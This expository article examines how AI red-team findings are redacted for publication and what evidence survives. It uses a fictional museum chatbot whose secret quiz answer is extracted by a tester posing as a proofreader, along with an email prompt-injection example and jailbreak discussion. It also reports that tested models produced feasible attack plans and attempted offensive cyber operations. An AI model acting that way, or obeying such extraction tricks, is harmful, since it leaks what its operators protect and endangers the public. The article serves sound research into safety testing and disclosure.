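# How AI red-team findings are redacted for publication, and what evidence survives

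## What a red-team finding contains and why parts of it are withheld

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The testers, who may work for the developer or come from outside, try to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, leak private data or ignore the limits its makers set. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the name to the US military, which had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States as early as the 1960s. Computer security later adopted the term.

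Large AI developers now red-team their models before release and publish results, often in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. They rarely publish everything, because a full account of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it and may also contain company secrets or people's names. Readers usually get a sanitized version, in which the publisher has removed, blurred or delayed parts of the record, so they have to decide how much to believe its claims from only some of the evidence.

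### Red teaming, benchmarks and penetration tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer. Participants in a December 2024 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that the field has no best practices (CSET, 2025). A red-team finding is the documented result of a deliberate attack of this kind, whether or not it uncovered a flaw.

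Benchmark designers fix the questions and the scoring rule in advance and put the same questions to every model, so that people can compare the scores. A red-teamer instead reads each reply and adapts the next attempt. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) made "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" one of their eight lessons, because a benchmark can only cover kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, while new abilities bring new kinds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also separates the two and leaves red-team testing out of its guidance on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

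In practice, red teaming and benchmarking overlap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", for which one good example is enough, but that testers increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* how OpenAI builds automated tests from outside testers' findings, so an attack first tried on a hunch may become a benchmark question.

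AI red-teaming is related to an older practice, the penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system, within set limits of time, resources and skill, to find weaknesses that an intruder could use. This definition is close to the wording of a US government security control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reprints as *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. A penetration test usually targets software and networks, and the weakness is usually a specific flaw that an engineer can identify. An AI red team more often tests a model's behaviour using ordinary language, and a message that works once may fail the next time. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should merge with the security profession's own red teams, because a real attacker will use whichever weakness is available. Among the papers they compared, none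 of the 69 on cyber red teams reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 on AI red teams reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software.

### One finding, field by field

Suppose a museum runs a weekly quiz with a small prize and has a chat assistant on its website. The assistant's instructions include the quiz answer so that it can give hints, but it must not reveal the answer. A tester gets the assistant to reveal it. The case is fictional and harmless, so every field of the record can appear in full.

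| Field | Entry in the museum's full report |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Assistant 3.2, on a language model rented from a supplier; temperature (how much replies vary) 0.7; 400 words of standing instructions |
| Threat model | A visitor with the public chat window and no technical training, who wants the prize |
| Attack text | Three messages in which the tester poses as the quiz's proofreader |
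| Transcript | All 40 conversations, with times and the tester's account name |
| Attempts and successes | 40 conversations, 6 successes |
| Grading rule | A success is a reply that names the answer or leaves only one possible answer; two people grade each conversation |
| Tester skill and hours | One tester with two years' experience; five hours; no example attacks in the tester's instructions |
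| Severity | Low: the museum loses a mug |
| Fix status | New standing instructions in version 3.3; 40 new conversations, 0 successes |

OpenAI's outside testers, according to Ahmad and colleagues, commonly record the prompt and the model's output, the subject area, a risk level, and how they determined that level. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated platform that gives each finding a severity, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, the most effective prompt with its reply, the attack strategy, and a link to the whole conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft break an attack down into system, actor, procedure, weakness and impact. In their example, the system is an assistant that summarizes email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with hidden instructions (the procedure), the model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions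 from other text it reads (the weakness), and the user gets a malicious link (the impact).

Some of these fields look administrative but are important for interpreting a finding. The version matters because testers often work on an early snapshot without its final safeguards, and what they find there may not hold for the released product. The tester's circumstances matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found engagements that ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, with testers ranging from untrained volunteers to licensed professionals. They then had one AI attacker produce 22,500 attacks on five models, changing only its instructions. When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4 percent without them. The instructions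 with examples also differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. The researchers still conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions used to produce it, which seems right.

### Why publishers hold parts back

The most obvious reason to withhold parts of a finding is the information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. Someone could copy the attack text, and the transcript may contain the dangerous answer itself. The grading rule can also be hazardous, because people who grade instructions for something dangerous need a description of correct instructions. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, described the worry as giving adversaries "a blueprint for exploitation". Feffer, Qian and colleagues faced this risk in their own results, some of which included usable detail on making a poison. They published enough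 to show that the detail was there but left out the operative steps. They offer the complete collection of attacks and replies only on request, to researchers and to safety teams at the developers concerned.

To protect trade secrets, developers may withhold a different set of fields: the version and settings, the standing instructions, and the fix. Describing how engineers repaired a safeguard can reveal how it works. CSET lists proprietary data among the understandable reasons for companies' silence about their testing. Secrecy can also shape a finding before anyone writes it down. Ahmad and colleagues mention that a developer may keep testing in-house where intellectual property or legal considerations make outside testers impractical.

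A contract with a third party can also force an organization to withhold findings it wants to publish. The museum rents its language model, and the supplier's contract may forbid it to name the model or publish any test results. If the contract bans publishing results, the museum must withhold even the count of 6 in 40, though it would not help an attacker. Licences also affect which models get tested. Feffer, Qian and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out.

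Privacy is a reason to withhold parts of the transcript and the tester's entry. Transcripts contain account names and times, and when the flaw is a data leak, the leaked data is itself the proof. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which testers extracted private user data from the system. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers, so a recording that proves the flaw would also reveal what the user sounds like. Testers may have their own reasons to stay anonymous, and a description of a tester's rare expertise can identify them even if their name is removed.

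The last reason applies even to harmless material. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that evaluators can reduce this contamination by keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation program that goes further by giving developers no access to the test data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If the museum wants to try the proofreader messages on every future version, it has a reason to withhold them, along with the transcripts and any grading notes that contain the answers.

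Nearly every reason for withholding applies to the attack text and the transcript, while very few apply to the number of attempts, the tester's hours and the severity rating. Publishers still leave out these safer fields. None of the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied came with a complete account of its cost, which they thought relatively low-risk to release. They recommend that anyone who withholds or delays a detail justify doing so. It is worth asking for a justification when the number of attempts is missing, because readers can't tell from the omission whether the publisher was embarrassed by the number or bound by a contract.

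### What a reader may want to know

Readers of a finding commonly ask whether the flaw existed, how often it occurs, how severe it is, whether the developer has fixed it, and whether the report omits other findings. The fields that help answer one of these questions may not help with another.

One genuine transcript is enough to show that a flaw exists, provided the finding also gives the model version and a grading rule that excludes false alarms. (Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which automated graders frequently marked safe replies from one model, Claude 2.1, as harmful.) Showing that a flaw is absent is much harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should sway a reader who is undecided between two hypotheses, that the model misbehaves at a rate *p* or at half that rate. After *n* independent trials without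 a failure, the reader should multiply the odds on the worse hypothesis by [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. With 520 trials and *p* at one in a hundred, those odds shrink about fourteenfold. With *p* at one in a thousand, the factor is 0.77, so the odds change little. A documented failure to find a flaw can therefore be strong evidence about common misbehaviour but almost no evidence about rare misbehaviour.

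Frequency depends on the counts and on the unit the testers counted. The museum's 6 in 40 is 15 percent per conversation. A visitor who can start ten conversations has about an 80 percent chance of getting the answer at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and a publisher could truthfully print either number. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a case of this confusion in the research literature, where one attack method scored 89 percent and another 31. The first method got 392 replies to each request and succeeded if any of them was bad, while the second got only one reply. If each reply has a one percent chance of being bad, 392 replies will include at least one bad one 98 percent of the time.

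Severity is a judgment, and readers can assess it only if they know who the imagined attacker is and what the system does. Without the threat model or the reasons for a rating, they have to trust the rater. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model poses far more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with fiction. The museum's "low" rating is based on the mug. If the same three messages drew out visitors' home addresses, the rating would be higher.

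"Resolved" can mean that engineers removed the cause, that they blocked this one wording, or that somebody tried the attack again and it didn't work. The museum's retest of 40 clean conversations is decent evidence of improvement, but a flaw that still worked 7 percent of the time would produce 40 clean conversations in about one retest out of twenty. Many AI flaws have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. In the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed, the developers often left out the details of their fixes, and the reviewers found it difficult to tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems.

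A finding can't show whether other findings were left out. The museum's record could be complete and honest even if four worse findings were withheld. To rule that out, a reader needs information about the whole exercise, such as the total number of findings and which areas the testers covered and skipped. The public saw specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises, and in one of those three the developer, Anthropic, released the full set of 38,961 attacks.

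### Reproduction and independent verification

Reproduction means running the same test again and comparing the results, while independent verification means checking a claim without relying on the word of the party that made it. Either can happen without the other. If the museum's own staff repeat the 40 conversations, they have reproduced the finding, but an outsider still has only the museum's word. An outside examiner who reads the original logs on the museum's server and counts the successes has verified the count without rerunning the test.

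Of the two, reproduction requires more fields. It needs the attack text, the exact version and settings, and the grading rule, which are largely the fields that publishers have most reason to withhold. Even with all of them, the numbers will not match exactly, because the replies vary. If an attack's true success rate is 15 percent, 40 conversations could easily produce anywhere from two to ten successes. An outsider who reuses the museum's grading rule will also repeat any mistakes in it.

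A successful repair also makes the finding harder to verify. Once version 3.3 is live, the proofreader messages stop working, and someone who tries them on the website sees the same result as if the museum had invented the finding. Unless the museum keeps version 3.2 available to examiners, they have only the records made at the time.

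## How publishers decide which details are dangerous

Whether a publisher is right to withhold a detail that an outsider would need to repeat a test depends on the detail. Biologists have argued about how to decide this for longer than AI developers have.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for these decisions. Bostrom sorts hazards partly by what the reader learns. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous without specifics because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes knowing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options, and a document that identifies the best ones spares them a long search.

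In the museum's case, the tester's three messages are data, "pose as the quiz's proofreader" is an idea, and a headline about the museum's leaky assistant draws attention. Deleting the messages removes only the data, so a publisher that blacks out the transcript but describes the trick in the summary has protected very little.

### Judging a single detail

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) refined these ideas for biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argue that the danger of a fact depends partly on who might use it, so a single scale from openness to secrecy is inadequate. If the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, a publisher can share details that are easy to discover, because those groups probably know them already. If there are many unskilled misusers, publishing even an easy step is risky, because most of them may never manage it alone. Attacks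 written in ordinary language mostly raise this second concern, since anyone who can paste text can use the museum's messages, including people who would never have thought of posing as a proofreader.

A publisher also has to consider how much a detail adds to what people can already find. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece matters less while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. That piece may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. They also single out information that can make up for something else a misuser lacks.

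How specific a detail is depends partly on how much work a reader would still have to do to misuse it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board asks whether misuse would take "little or no additional information" and only skills and materials that are easy to get. The text of a working attack fits that description, unlike most warnings that a certain type of attack exists.

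Some details are dangerous mainly because they could work elsewhere. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mice published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that the same change would work in smallpox, a related virus. AI testers similarly have to consider whether an attack on one model would work on others. If the proofreader messages exploit a weakness in the language model the museum rents, they may work on every other assistant built on that model, even if the museum's new version blocks them.

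A detail is less dangerous if there is a defence against it, and NSABB suggests that it may be right to delay publishing a result until countermeasures are widely available. In software, the countermeasure is usually a patch, and there is an obvious company to tell. Partnership on AI, which coordinates discussion of publication norms among AI researchers, points out that AI research often lacks such a company. For example, no one can issue a patch that stops people from being fooled by realistic fake video.

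Finally, other people may find the detail anyway. Partnership on AI tells researchers to ask how likely that is and how soon it would happen. Secrecy can be short-lived. For example, outside researchers rediscovered quantum-computer circuits that Google had withheld. A short head start still helps if defenders use it. Lewis and colleagues add that a detail can become more dangerous with time, for instance when a technique is about to get much cheaper.

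NSABB's reviewers first assess the risks, then ask whether the harm would be so severe, immediate and easy to cause that no benefit could justify publication. If not, they weigh the benefits and can then change the content, timing or audience. The board concedes that the outcome depends on "informed but subjective judgments". Lewis and colleagues think that an unsure publisher should usually be cautious, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

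### The bird flu papers

NSABB's best-known case divided the board. In autumn 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Scientists had not known before then whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals.

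The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but remove the data that would let others repeat the experiments or make the viruses. This recommendation was unprecedented, and in 2005 the board had supported open publication of work on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus. The journals agreed to consider the cuts only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full details, and the government began looking for a way to give them access.

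In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, who agreed unanimously that nobody could put such a process in place quickly. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), the group preferred full publication, but NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the US infectious-disease institute, objected.

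When NSABB met again in March, it had revised papers, new data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains in animals, and American redactions might damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning needs. The six dissenters found Fouchier's revised manuscript "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon.

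Officials had also told the board that legal and security problems ruled out sharing the details with only some people, so the choice seemed to be full publication or none. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) calls this "one big reason" for the reversal. Export law caused much of the trouble. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while researchers share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, and US and Dutch controls took effect, which made it harder to send the papers even to the intended recipients. Foreign experts could read the new versions at the March meeting only under special licences from both governments, and they had to hand back their paper copies afterwards.

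*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the all-or-nothing choice to a 1985 US directive. It describes the policy as either open publication or classification, and notes that classification was not feasible for work done in an unclassified setting.

The reversal supports openness less than it may seem to, because the papers had changed between the two votes and NSABB still wanted Fouchier's to omit anything that would enable a reader to build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. Both sides also asked for a way to share sensitive results selectively, but NSABB reported in November that no such system existed.

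### Guidance on who may see what

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The public gets the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get full threat models, detailed methods and the techniques evaluators used to bring out the model's abilities. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets stay with those responsible for the model's safety and others who need them for a decision. A vulnerability can go to a wider audience once the developer has patched it, or after a preset period such as twelve months.

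Under this scheme, the museum could publish most of its record, including the tester's skill, the main result, and the severity before and after the fix. It would keep the attack text private until the new version was live.

The right tier can also depend on the result. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to misuse. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level. Both practices are reasonable, but together they leave the most alarming results with the least public evidence. A reader who knows this might guess from an unusually thin report that the model crossed the threshold.

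The scheme comes from the Forum, whose members are developers with commercial secrets to protect. Its guidance cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private. One way publication norms can go wrong, according to Partnership on AI, is that a company protects intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility." Many of the Forum's own experts wanted to publish the techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, but there was no consensus, so the details went to trusted networks. The Forum does suggest that evaluators could publish how many hours they spent, a low-risk number that publishers often omit.

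Partnership on AI offers authors a wider choice of release methods. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its guide for researchers treats openness as a spectrum. Authors can delay publication until protective measures are ready, release weaker versions first, announce a date in advance, or wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to the same result. They can also describe an insight without releasing the model or data behind it, or share the work only with people who request access, though vetting those people is difficult, according to the guide.

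Biosecurity specialists have made similar proposals. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a review before authors submit a paper, agreed criteria for redacting methods or delaying their publication, and data-sharing platforms that vary access by user and record who viewed what. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* applies tiered access to the tools rather than to test results, and aims to balance security against fair access for researchers.

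For one of its own studies of AI and biology, Microsoft has built a system close to what the two journals wanted in 2012. The company explains in *When AI Meets Biology* that it divided the data and code by hazard and gave control of access to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

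### Openness and restraint

Perhaps the best evidence for openness is a case in which withholding data delayed the discovery of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize. With the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, so fewer groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original report by showing that an existing antitoxin worked. Keim, who had declined to support full publication of the bird flu papers at the WHO meeting, later wrote a commentary on the case. Lewis and colleagues quote its statement that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

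Red-team testers can make the same kind of error. They may overrate a model's dangerous ability because they graded badly, or overrate a safeguard because they attacked it badly, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell. Openness also helps defenders. Some experts thought the mousepox paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

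Publishers have a strong reason to withhold a detail, because they can release it later and can't take it back once it is published. But delay can also do permanent damage. Lewis and colleagues make this point about bird flu by treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the mutations might help a terrorist, while withholding them might help the virus spread unnoticed.

Withholding a dangerous detail also fails if one person publishes it. Lee cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who describes unrestricted sharing of hazardous information as a "tragedy of the commons". Suppose ten teams hold the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the other teams' caution then does little good. A team inclined to publish should therefore find out whether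 others already know the detail and why they haven't published it.

A clumsy attempt to conceal a finding can do more harm than publishing it or quietly withholding it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A public dispute over whether to release a result also draws attention to it. Lewis and colleagues and NSABB both advise considering the hazard before the work begins. For a red team, this would mean agreeing on the publication rules before testing starts, which also helps because nobody yet knows which results will be embarrassing.

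### A jailbreak and a biology uplift result

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. While it still works, there is a strong case for withholding the text, because people with no skill can use it exactly as written. Other attackers may find it soon, but that is mainly a reason to fix it quickly. Once the developer has blocked the attack, most of the danger is gone and the text can still help other defenders, so a time limit on secrecy makes sense. If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, one developer's patch doesn't protect them, and the publisher should check with those companies before releasing the text. None of this is a reason to withhold the number of attempts and successes, even on the first day.

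An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Typically, researchers compare the results of a group that uses the model with those of a group that uses ordinary sources such as a search engine. In biology, the most hazardous part of a positive result may be the breakdown by step, since it could show misusers which difficult step the model helps with. A developer can add safeguards, but it can't remove the underlying knowledge from the world, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Keeping the breakdown secret for twelve months may achieve little, because laboratory techniques may be cheaper by then.

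When a study finds no uplift, publishers have much less to hide and more reason to explain how it was done, because a study with too few participants, or with participants who barely knew how to use the model, could also find no difference. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the participants' expertise, the baseline performance and any concerns about statistical power, which readers need to know to notice such problems. It would still share the detailed methods only within trusted networks or keep them private, which seems too cautious when the result is reassuring and the tasks are harmless.

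A finding of large uplift is the hardest for a reader to judge, because the developer has good reason to publish only a risk level and send the details to agencies and other developers who can act on them. The public then depends on reviewers whom the developer may have chosen.

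## What each kind of redaction does to the evidence

After deciding which details are dangerous, a publisher can black them out, rewrite the sentences that contain them, report only an average or withhold the entire document. Any of these might protect the same secret, but some remove far more evidence than others.

### Eight operations

The table shows what eight kinds of redaction do to the museum's record, in which a tester got the quiz answer in 6 of 40 conversations before the fix and in none of 40 after it. The entries assume that whatever the museum publishes is true. A reader who doubts the museum can conclude less in nearly every row, because the transcripts are missing or cut.

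| Operation | Did the flaw exist? | How often does it occur? | How severe is it? | Is it fixed? | Were other findings left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked deletion of attack text and transcripts | Yes | Yes, the counts remain | Partly: a rating without the replies behind it | Yes, the retest remains | Partly: readers can see the gaps |
| Unmarked deletion | Yes | Partly: some attempts may be missing | Partly: a caveat may be missing | Partly | No |
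| Paraphrase ("most attempts succeeded") | Yes | No | Partly: a label such as "limited" | Partly: "mitigated" has several meanings | No |
| Truncated examples | Partly: the cut may hide whether the attack worked | No | Partly: the worst lines go first | No | No |
| Aggregation | Partly: somewhere among the tests | Partly: an average | No | Partly: if a second average follows the fix | Partly: if the total covers every test |
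| Anonymized models | Partly: in some model | Partly: for no named product | Partly: it depends on the product | No | No |
| Delay | Not until release | Not until release | Not until release | Not until release | Not until release |
| Suppression of the whole report | No | No | No | No | No |

Marked deletion usually does the least damage to the evidence. In October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director responded to a lawsuit from a nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, by withholding in full all 30 records (60 pages) it had found on the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. But it did supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, and the legal exemptions the office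 claimed for it, so anyone who wants to contest the secrecy knows what to contest. Black bars in a red-team report help readers in a similar way, but a bar's length and position can hint at what is under it, which gives a nervous publisher a reason to delete text without marking the deletion.

The harm from an unmarked deletion is harder to notice. Suppose the museum's tester had read the assistant's standing instructions beforehand, and the museum deletes the sentence that mentions this without marking the cut. The 6 in 40 result then seems to come from an ordinary visitor, and readers have no reason to question it. Unmarked deletions also make a publisher's complete reports less trustworthy, because readers who know about the practice can't tell which reports are complete. Even when a deletion is marked, only someone who can read the original, such as an outside reviewer, can judge whether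 the missing passage would change the conclusion.

When the dangerous part of a finding is the model's reply, a common compromise is to print only the beginning. This is decent evidence that the model didn't refuse, but poor evidence that it gave away anything useful. If the museum prints only "The answer to this week's quiz is", readers can't tell whether the assistant named the right answer or made one up, since language models do both. They also can't tell whether the example is typical of the 40 conversations or the most striking of them. A sentence from the graders describing what was cut would help with the first problem, and the counts would help with the second.

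Averages can mislead even when every number behind them is right. Suppose instead that the tester had divided the 40 conversations equally among four scripts, and all six successes came from one of them. The average is still 15 percent, but that script worked 60 percent of the time, and a visitor who wanted the prize would soon stop using the other three. Averaging severity is worse, because nine trivial flaws and one disastrous one average out to fairly mild. Totals have one advantage over most of the other operations, which is that readers can work out how many findings they are not seeing from a statement like "We found ten flaws and describe three."

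In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested whether the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, would help plan an attack with explosives or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO named all four but anonymized their results, randomly assigning each one a scenario and a letter from A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Every platform produced a plan that GAO considered feasible, in under 12 hours.

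Because all four platforms failed, the letters hide very little about whether the flaw existed. If only three had failed, readers would have had to suspect all four. The letters do hide which platform failed at which task, so a customer doesn't know which company to ask about a repair. The companies' officials generally said they would keep improving safety, but readers can't check that against a particular result. The letters also prevent comparisons between the platforms, though these would have been less informative anyway because each platform faced only one of the two scenarios.

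Delaying publication does not in principle destroy any evidence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* has a publication date of October 16, 2026, and was released to the public 33 days later, on November 18. Until a report appears, outsiders can't tell delay from suppression unless the publisher has announced that the report exists and when it will be released. After a long delay, the tested model may no longer be available to rerun the test, and readers may wonder whether anyone has edited the transcripts. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the transcripts at the start would remove that doubt.

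### When a number becomes a word

Paraphrasing a sentence can remove more evidence than deleting it, although paraphrase looks gentler because a sentence is still there. Three short calculations, all using invented numbers, illustrate how much more.

Suppose testers try an attack 20 times and it works 15 times. The observed rate is 75 percent, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because 20 attempts is a small sample. Statisticians express this with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 uses. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. With *n* attempts, an observed success share *s*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

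[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If an attack succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is about 53 to 89 percent. That range is wide, but it rules out both a rare fluke and an attack that always works.

If the publisher writes only that "most attempts succeeded", readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the success rate, because they don't know the numbers of successes and attempts. The phrase fits 15 successes in 20 attempts, but it also fits 2 in 3, which gives an interval of 21 to 94 percent, and 150 in 200, which gives 69 to 80 percent. Printing "75 percent" without the number of attempts is only a little better, because the figure could come from 3 successes in 4, which gives 30 to 95 percent.

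Leaving out the number of attempts matters even more when the testers found nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Success rates above that threshold, known as the rule of three, are hard to reconcile with a clean result. After 300 clean attempts, a reader can be fairly confident that the attack works less than about 1 percent of the time, and after 30, less than about 10 percent.

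"Our testers did not succeed" describes both results, although one bound is ten times the other. It would also describe five failed attempts, for which the exact bound is 45 percent. If the publisher withholds *n*, the reader can't calculate a bound. Even a large *n* may make the system look safer than it is, because the rule assumes independent attempts, and 300 small rewordings of one bad idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The reader therefore also needs to know how varied the attacks were, and a list of broad categories would usually be enough.

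The third calculation concerns a summary such as "no critical issues". Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a system is safe, which means odds of 4 to 1. Reading the summary should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often publishers would print it about a safe system divided by how often they would print it about an unsafe one. If it appears in 90 percent of safe cases and 30 percent of unsafe ones, the ratio is 3, and the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent.

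If nobody has defined "critical", a publisher can describe most bad results as something milder. Suppose the sentence reporting no critical findings now appears in 80 percent of unsafe cases and 90 percent of safe ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the odds that the system is safe rise only from 4 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is about 82 percent. The wording is the same as it would be with a fixed definition, and perhaps the system is too, but the reader has less assurance that the publisher would have had to write something else if the results had been bad. Defining "critical" before the tests began would restore most of that assurance and would seldom help an attacker.

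### Selective reporting and silence

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. It can happen even when the published text is unaltered.

The museum's old assistant gave up the answer in about 15 percent of conversations, so a batch of ten conversations will come out clean about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰). If the museum runs five batches and publishes only the best one, it will have a clean batch to show about 67 percent of the time, which makes a clean batch much weaker evidence that the assistant doesn't leak. The published log would be genuine, and an outsider who inspected it would find nothing wrong. Readers could correct for the selection if they knew there had been five batches. Selection can also make a system look worse than it is, for instance when a critic posts the one bad reply in a hundred.

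Silence can also be informative if readers know that a test took place and that the publisher was free to report it. With the first set of invented numbers above, a publisher does not print "no critical issues" in 10 percent of safe cases and 70 percent of unsafe ones. A reader who hears nothing should lower their confidence that the system is safe from 80 percent to about 36 percent. If the publisher never reports on any system, silence is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe, and the reader should stay at 80 percent.

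Something close to that blanket silence began in the United States in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main unit for testing AI models. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The directive reportedly came amid worry that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about the reported order, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a center that had stopped publishing its research. Under such a policy, readers can't infer anything about a model from the lack of a CAISI report on it.

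CAISI's silence is harder to interpret because some of its results have come out, and readers have to guess why others haven't. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The evaluators found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The same letter complains that CAISI refuses to publish its findings on content manipulation in Chinese AI.

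### The withheld toxin sequence

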